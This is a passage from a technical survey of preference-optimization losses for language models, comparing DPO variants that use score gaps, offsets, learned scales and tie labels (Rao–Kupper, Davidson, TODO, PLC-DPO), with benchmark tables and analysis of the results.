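| Offset equal to the score gap | 63% | 11.9% |
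| Weight equal to the score gap | 54% | 11.4% |
| Compared preferences, pairs represented equally | 57% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, chosen at random | 64% | 14.7% |

Using the score gap as the offset scored well on UltraRM but did not help on AlpacaEval. UltraRM's training data included UltraFeedback, so it may give higher scores to models that reproduce that dataset's preferences. Only the random comparisons beat DPO on both measures. They make wide-gap pairs appear more often, which combines an offset, a filter and a weight.

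This is also the only one of these studies to break a result down by score gap. The version that represented pairs equally predicted 79% of the test labels, compared with 71% for DPO. Its gain came from pairs with narrow gaps, and it lost accuracy on pairs with wide ones. Yet the answers it generated were worse than the random version's. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noisy preferences. Their measure can't confirm this, because a model would predict the judge's labels on near-ties more accurately whether it had learned real differences in quality or the judge's quirks.

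#### Comparisons on the same data

When researchers train models with several losses on the same human preferences, using the size of the score gap helps only slightly. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO in three ways.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| DPO with an offset | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| DPO with a weight | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

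The differences on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are well within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues had removed every pair whose average preference rounded to zero (22% of the samples), so the data lacked the pairs on which the losses would, in principle, differ most.

Khorasani and colleagues add a second ingredient, a scale $q$ for each prompt, so that the loss can respond less sharply where preferences seem less certain. With $k$ for the strength of the preference and $\tau$ for the size of the offset per step, the loss is

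$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{m_\theta - \tau k}{q(x)}\right)\right]$$

Khorasani and colleagues train five preliminary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure how far each falls short of or exceeds the offsets on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns to predict $q$, which lies between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. Falling short favors a larger $q$. They caution that a shortfall may reflect difficult prompts or errors by the preliminary models as well as disagreement between people.

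The table shows win rates against DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as the judge and ties counted as half a win.

| Loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Offset by strength | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO (soft labels) | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' offsets | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Offset and learned scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
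| The same, averaged per token | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The best method combines an offset, per-token averaging and a learned scale. On the larger model, the version without the learned scale had a win rate of 56.6%, so neither the scale nor the averaging helped much without the other. On AlpacaEval, the full method had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the learned scale and 16.4% for DPO. Each figure comes from one training run, and Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the other losses.

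MMPO did slightly worse than DPO on both models. This fits the theory poorly, because MMPO is the only loss in the table with a finite target that shrinks as the preference weakens. But the data contained no ties, and even a weak preference may be quite reliable. In the earlier comparison of individual raters, which left out most contested pairs, agreement on weak preferences was 96%. If a soft label gives such a preference a probability of 73%, it discards information that DPO would use. The test therefore shows that soft labels can hurt on pairs with a real winner, but not whether they help on near-ties.

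### When the judge's scale is wrong

DPO has an advantage over all of these losses because it needs only the order of the scores, so stretching or compressing a judge's scale doesn't change any labels. If the loss uses the score gap, the developer also has to know how much difference in quality one point represents.

Suppose the judge scores the same responses out of 100 instead of 10. With $\eta$ still at 1, RPO's target for A–B rises from 0.1 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the intended increase in A's probability relative to B's is then 22,000-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Because ODPO uses the logarithm of the gap, the new scale adds 2.3 to every offset. The offset for A–B becomes zero, so the loss on that pair is the same as ordinary DPO.

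Different types of reward model also score on very different scales. According to Wang and colleagues, a model trained to predict people's helpfulness ratings typically gives scores between 0 and 4, while their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark. NVIDIA used the first type for RPO and set $\eta$ to 1. This amounts to assuming that when two responses differ by one point, judges prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, but there is no particular reason to expect that figure from a model trained to predict ratings.

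A developer can check the conversion by asking people, or a better judge, to compare a sample of pairs at each gap size. If A beats B 60% of the time, $\eta$ should be about 4. But with the same $\eta$, the target for A–D is 22.7, so a single multiplier works only if the log odds of winning rise in proportion to the gap. The developer can avoid this assumption by fitting a curve from gaps to win rates and using the fitted win rates as soft labels.

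The target should be smaller when the scores contain random error. If two responses are equally good and each score has an error of about half a point, the recorded gap averages 0.56. At $\beta = 0.1$, RPO would then multiply the likelihood of one response relative to the other by nearly 300, though these errors would tend to cancel across many similar pairs. In the earlier example where half of any score gap was error, halving $\eta$ would correct for the error on average.

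A consistent bias does not average out, but a finite target limits its effect. If the judge adds 0.3 points for length, RPO trains the model to favor the longer of two equally good responses by an implicit margin of 0.3, a factor of about 20. DPO sets no limit on this margin. Rho proves a bound on how much errors in the reward model can distort MADPO's loss, but part of the bound does not shrink with more data. The proof also treats the best-fitting reward model as correct, so the bound does not cover bias in the labels.

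### Reinforcement learning on scores

Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly, so it keeps the size of the gaps unless the developer normalizes them away. Wang and colleagues used REINFORCE, sampling four responses per prompt and weighting each one's update by its advantage, here its score minus the average of the other three. The best response has an advantage of 0.1 if the scores are 8.6, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.5, but an advantage of 8 if they are 9, 1, 1 and 1. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. In both groups, the best response gets 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so a near-tie has as much influence as a clear win. Wang and colleagues' REINFORCE model scored 85.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.8% for DPO. Preserving the gaps may have helped, but REINFORCE also trained on fresh samples from the policy. PPO, another reinforcement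 learning algorithm, used fresh samples and the same reward model but reached only 58.6%, so the choice of algorithm mattered too.

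## What changes when a tie gets its own label?

In the Bradley–Terry model, one response or the other must win. When a judge calls A and B equal, a developer using standard DPO has to pick a winner or discard the pair. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the model to allow ties in 1967, as did Roger Davidson in 1970. Recent versions of DPO use these extensions to give tied pairs their own loss.

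### Wins, losses and ties

In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge names a winner only if one response seems better by more than a threshold $\alpha$. For a pair with implicit margin $m$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,P(\text{win})\,P(\text{loss})$$

The first formula is the DPO formula with a constant offset of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

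Davidson's model has no threshold. It ties the probability of a draw to the probabilities of the other two outcomes, with a constant $\nu$ that sets how common draws are:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m} + 2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(\text{win})\,P(\text{loss})}$$

The table gives the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss at two implicit margins.

| Model | Margin of 0 (win, tie, loss) | Margin of 3 (win, tie, loss) |
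|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 50%, –, 50% | 95.3%, –, 4.7% |
| Rao–Kupper, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 37.8%, 24.5%, 37.8% | 92.4%, 4.7%, 2.9% |
| Rao–Kupper, $\alpha = \log 3$ | 25%, 50%, 25% | 87.0%, 11.4%, 1.6% |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 25%, 50%, 25% | 66.8%, 29.8%, 3.3% |

At a margin of 3, a win is 20 times as likely as a loss under both Bradley–Terry and Davidson. Under Rao–Kupper with $\alpha = \log 3$, it is 53 times as likely.

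The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded outcome. For a tie, its slope is

$$\text{Rao–Kupper: } \sigma(\alpha+m) - \sigma(\alpha-m), \qquad \text{Davidson } (\nu=1)\text{: } \tfrac12 - \sigma(-m/2)$$

Both slopes are zero when $m$ is zero, so at the start of training a tie label has no effect on A and B, whereas DPO would push them apart with a weight of one half. If training on other pairs then raises the margin between A and B to 3, the slope is 0.85 under Rao–Kupper (with $\alpha = \log 3$) and 0.32 under Davidson, and training on the tie lowers the margin. At a margin of −3, the slopes have the same size but training on the tie raises the margin.

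Pairs with a winner still have no finite optimum in either model. Rao–Kupper initially gives them more weight than DPO does, 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the judge's tiny preference for A over B is recorded as a win, the new loss therefore reinforces it more strongly than DPO would at first.

Davidson's formulas simplify when $\nu$ is 1. The probability of a win becomes $\sigma(m/2)^2$, and that of a tie becomes $2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$. Taking logarithms gives the loss of ordinary DPO with $\beta$ halved, each clear pair entered twice, and each tied pair entered once in each direction. This is DPO with balanced tie labels, which the blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* recommends as a remedy for spurious features. Rao–Kupper also amounts to entering each tie in both directions, but with an offset and with each clear pair entered only once.

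### Translation and summarization

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built two versions of DPO, DPO-RK and DPO-D, one on each model. They set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$ and $\nu$ to 1 without tuning either.

Two of their tasks were translating Chinese and French into English with the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ. They sampled several translations of each sentence and ranked them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. From each ranking they took one clear pair and one tied pair, which was the two translations with the closest scores, so ties made up half of the data. The third task was summarizing Reddit posts from TL;DR with Pythia-2.8B. They used a model already trained with DPO to identify the pairs of summaries that seemed similar in quality, about one-eighth of the total.

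They trained each model at many values of $\beta$ and recorded its output quality and its KL divergence from the reference model. The table shows the best quality for each kind of training and, in brackets, the smallest divergence at which a model reached it. PairRM judged the summaries against human-written ones.

| Training | Chinese, BLEURT | French, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
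| None | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

(The table leaves out one DPO run on Chinese that scored 67.7 by writing repetitive translations three times as long as the reference texts. COMET, a second quality measure, put that model well below the untrained one.)

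On Chinese, both variants matched the best result from clear pairs while moving less than half as far from the reference model. They also did better on summaries at a similar distance. At a divergence of about 10, DPO on clear pairs had a win rate of 63.7% and DPO-D had 67.2%, although each figure is based on only 256 summaries. On French, the methods performed similarly. The DPO-RK model with the best French score wrote translations about 20% longer than the reference texts, and translations at several other settings were at least 40% longer.

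Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered the best score on all three tasks, though by only 0.1 points on French. The preference labels on those ties seem to have contained almost no information. On summarization with $\beta$ at 0.3, DPO had a win rate of 63.7% when trained on the clear pairs alone, 58.6% with the tied pairs added, and 60.9% with the tied pairs added and their labels reversed. The last two results differ by six summaries out of 256. When the same tied pairs were labeled as ties instead, DPO-RK reached 68.0% and DPO-D reached 68.8%.

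DPO-D at these settings is equivalent to DPO with balanced labels, so this experiment also tests balanced labels on ordinary text, which the hotel and emoji experiments did not.

### Why the model stays closer to the reference

Adding ties also usually kept models trained with ordinary DPO closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues explain this by considering the policy that would fit the true preferences perfectly. If judges split evenly between two responses, that policy keeps the responses' relative probability the same as in the reference model, so every tied pair helps keep the trained model close to the reference.

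In a single pass over the Chinese data, the average margin on the tied pairs hardly moved, even though every pair was labeled with a winner. One such pair would not act as an anchor by itself, but the arbitrary labels must have largely canceled out across the dataset, as the averaging argument implies for random errors.

Margins on the clear pairs still grew much less with the ties included than without them. A likely reason is that a tied pair whose margin stays near zero keeps a gradient weight near one half in DPO, so half of the data kept producing large gradients that canceled out. Under a tie loss, the gradient on such a pair is close to zero.

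Leaving ties out also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues measured implicit margins on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of Chinese translations that the models had not trained on. The table shows the margins' average and standard deviation with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
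| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

When the model was trained on clear pairs alone, its average margin on ties was close to zero only because large positive and negative margins offset each other. A margin of 13 implies a preference probability above 99.999%, and most tied pairs got a probability close to either 0 or 1. Filtering out near-ties therefore doesn't make a model neutral about them, because the model applies whatever it learned from the clear pairs, which may include a preference for longer responses. This training setting produced the overlong Chinese translations.

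The margins can also be used to guess whether a new pair is a tie. With the Rao–Kupper rule, the model trained on clear pairs recognized 33% of ties and 87% of clear pairs, while DPO-RK recognized 72% of ties and 75% of clear pairs.

Chen's slides on *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* describe later experiments that defined ties in other ways. Two translations counted as tied if different quality measures ranked them differently. For GSM8K math problems, a tie was a random pair of solutions from eight samples that were all correct. Chen reports that the variants beat DPO on clear pairs in both cases. The math ties are more convincing because both answers are known to be right, whereas quality measures that disagree about a translation may each reflect a real difference.

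### The same model on chat data

The loss in TODO has the same form as the DPO-RK loss, although Guo and colleagues present it as a new extension of Bradley–Terry. TODO uses a threshold of 0.5 instead of DPO-RK's 1.1 or so, so equally good responses tie about a quarter of the time instead of half.

Guo and colleagues called two UltraFeedback responses tied if their overall scores were equal. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs, with 0% to 30% ties, and trained two models on each set for three passes. The table gives the models' MT-Bench scores.

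| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO did better than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but its handling of ties can't be the whole reason. With Mistral, its lead was largest when the data contained no ties. Without ties, TODO is just DPO with a constant offset, so that lead must come from the offset. As the share of ties rose to 30%, TODO's score fell by 0.50 and DPO's by 0.32.

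Part of the fall may come from losing clear pairs, because the total stayed at 20,000 and ties replaced some of them. Chen and colleagues added their ties on top of the clear pairs, which better tests whether ties are worth keeping. Chance may also explain much of the fall. After DPO, Mistral's average on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning was 66.2% with no ties, 70.6% with 10% and 65.6% with 30%, and it is hard to see why 10% should help so much when 30% hurts.

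A separate comparison using Mistral was more favorable to TODO. Making 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs ties raised TODO's MT-Bench score from 5.85 to 5.96 and lowered DPO's from 5.94 to 5.55. Guo and colleagues also trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters had marked the ties themselves. With 17% ties, TODO's score rose from 5.52 to 5.83, but DPO's also rose, from 5.50 to 5.71.

On a tied pair, TODO's gradient is the slope given earlier multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two log probabilities, so it always pushes the two responses in opposite directions. It can keep a good response from becoming less likely relative to an equally good one, but it has no term that makes both more likely. The gradient therefore doesn't support Guo and colleagues' suggestion that TODO benefits because the model can learn the content and format of both tied responses at once.

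### Inferring ties during training

Most preference datasets don't record ties. PLC-DPO, the method by Cho and colleagues that sorts labels into right, reversed and tied, looks for them in the policy's own implicit margins. At each training step, it subtracts a running average from a pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is right, a low one that it is reversed, and one near zero that the pair is a tie. The method turns this evidence into three weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix three losses:

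$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q_{\text{right}} \log \sigma(m) \;-\; q_{\text{reversed}} \log \sigma(-m) \;+\; q_{\text{tie}} \log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

Like the other tie losses, the tie term is lowest when the implicit margin is zero. Its gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of at least one half at every nonzero margin, whereas the other losses' gradients shrink toward zero as the margin does.

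PLC-DPO then blends this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss, and the mixture counts for more when one of its weights dominates. The first 7% of training normally uses DPO alone because the margins provide little evidence that early.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on ties by replacing up to 30% of their UltraFeedback pairs with equally scored pairs. They used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of a DPO model. They ran the same test on RE-PO, which treats each label as either right or reversed.

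| Share of ties | PLC-DPO's win rate | RE-PO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3% | 46.8% |
| 5% | 60.7% | 45.1% |
| 10% | 59.7% | 44.9% |
| 20% | 64.4% | 51.3% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 51.6% |

These figures don't show whether PLC-DPO improves as ties are added, because the opponent in each row is a DPO model trained on the same altered data. PLC-DPO could get worse in every row and still win more often, as long as DPO got worse faster. RE-PO's rise of almost 5 points suggests that DPO is getting worse, since RE-PO has no way to treat a pair as tied. The figures do show that PLC-DPO copes with ties better than DPO. Measuring how well it copes in absolute terms would require a fixed opponent, which Cho and colleagues used in one of their tests with reversed labels.

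It is also doubtful that the tie weight caused the improvement. Cho and colleagues used a model trained on the original data to compute the weights for equal-score pairs and ordinary pairs.

| Average weight | Equal-score pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.711 | 0.789 |
| Reversed | 0.194 | 0.127 |
| Tie | 0.094 | 0.084 |

The method mostly treated exact ties as correctly labeled, and "reversed" ranked second. The running average is probably one cause. Once training has raised the average margin, a pair with zero margin falls below it, which the method counts as evidence of a reversed label. Mixing the "right" and "reversed" losses still weakens the push to separate tied responses, so the method can help without identifying ties.

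Results with human ratings were similar. On MultiPref, the average tie weight rose from 0.081 when raters were unanimous to 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most called a tie. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the original labels, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the "reversed" option lowered it to 51.6%.

### Where to draw the line

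A developer who labels ties from scores has to decide how small a score gap must be to count as a tie. If only equal scores count, the pair A–B goes into the data as a clear win for A. If the cutoff is half a point, A, B and C all tie, and D loses to each of them. These labels match the differences the judge could detect.

Any cutoff will give some equal pairs a winner or label some unequal pairs as ties. If each score has the half-point random error used earlier, a cutoff of 0.7 gives a winner to about a third of truly equal pairs and a tie label to about a third of pairs whose true difference is a full point. Raising the cutoff to 1.4 gives a winner to only 5% of the equal pairs, but labels 71% of the one-point pairs as ties. Those mistaken tie labels train the model to ignore real differences, whereas a finite target margin that shrinks with the score gap would keep some of them.

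The loss has a threshold too. Under Rao–Kupper, if a judge calls equally good responses tied a share $t$ of the time, the matching value is

$$e^{\alpha} = \frac{1+t}{1-t}$$

Chen and colleagues' setting corresponds to a $t$ of 50%. For a judge who recognizes 80% of true ties, $\alpha$ would be 2.2, and the starting weight on every clear pair would rise to 0.9. Adjusting the threshold for ties therefore also changes how strongly training acts on clear pairs. The threshold may not need to be exact, since Guo and colleagues found that performance changed little for values between 0.1 and 0.8.

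### Two bad answers

Raters may call a tie because both responses are excellent or because both are useless, and Cho and colleagues include both cases in their definition. The loss treats both cases identically. It keeps the relative probability of the two responses near its original value but does not control whether both become more or less likely.

Suppose the judge had also scored a fifth response, E, at 3.0, the same as D. Labeling D and E as tied doesn't train the model to avoid either of them. If training on the pair A–D has already made D less likely, the tie loss pushes E down but also pushes D back up. This does little harm when the data also contain the pair A–E, which pushes E down directly. When every response to a prompt is bad, there is no such pair, and tie labels leave the model as likely to give a bad answer as before.

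In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, tie labels would have removed the initial push to favor one refusal over another, but they would not have trained the model to refuse, or to stop complying on the pairs with two non-refusals. To train that, the developer needs to compare the non-refusals with a refusal, or label whether each response is acceptable on its own. A rating form with separate options for "both good" and "both bad" would at least show which pairs need this extra comparison or label.
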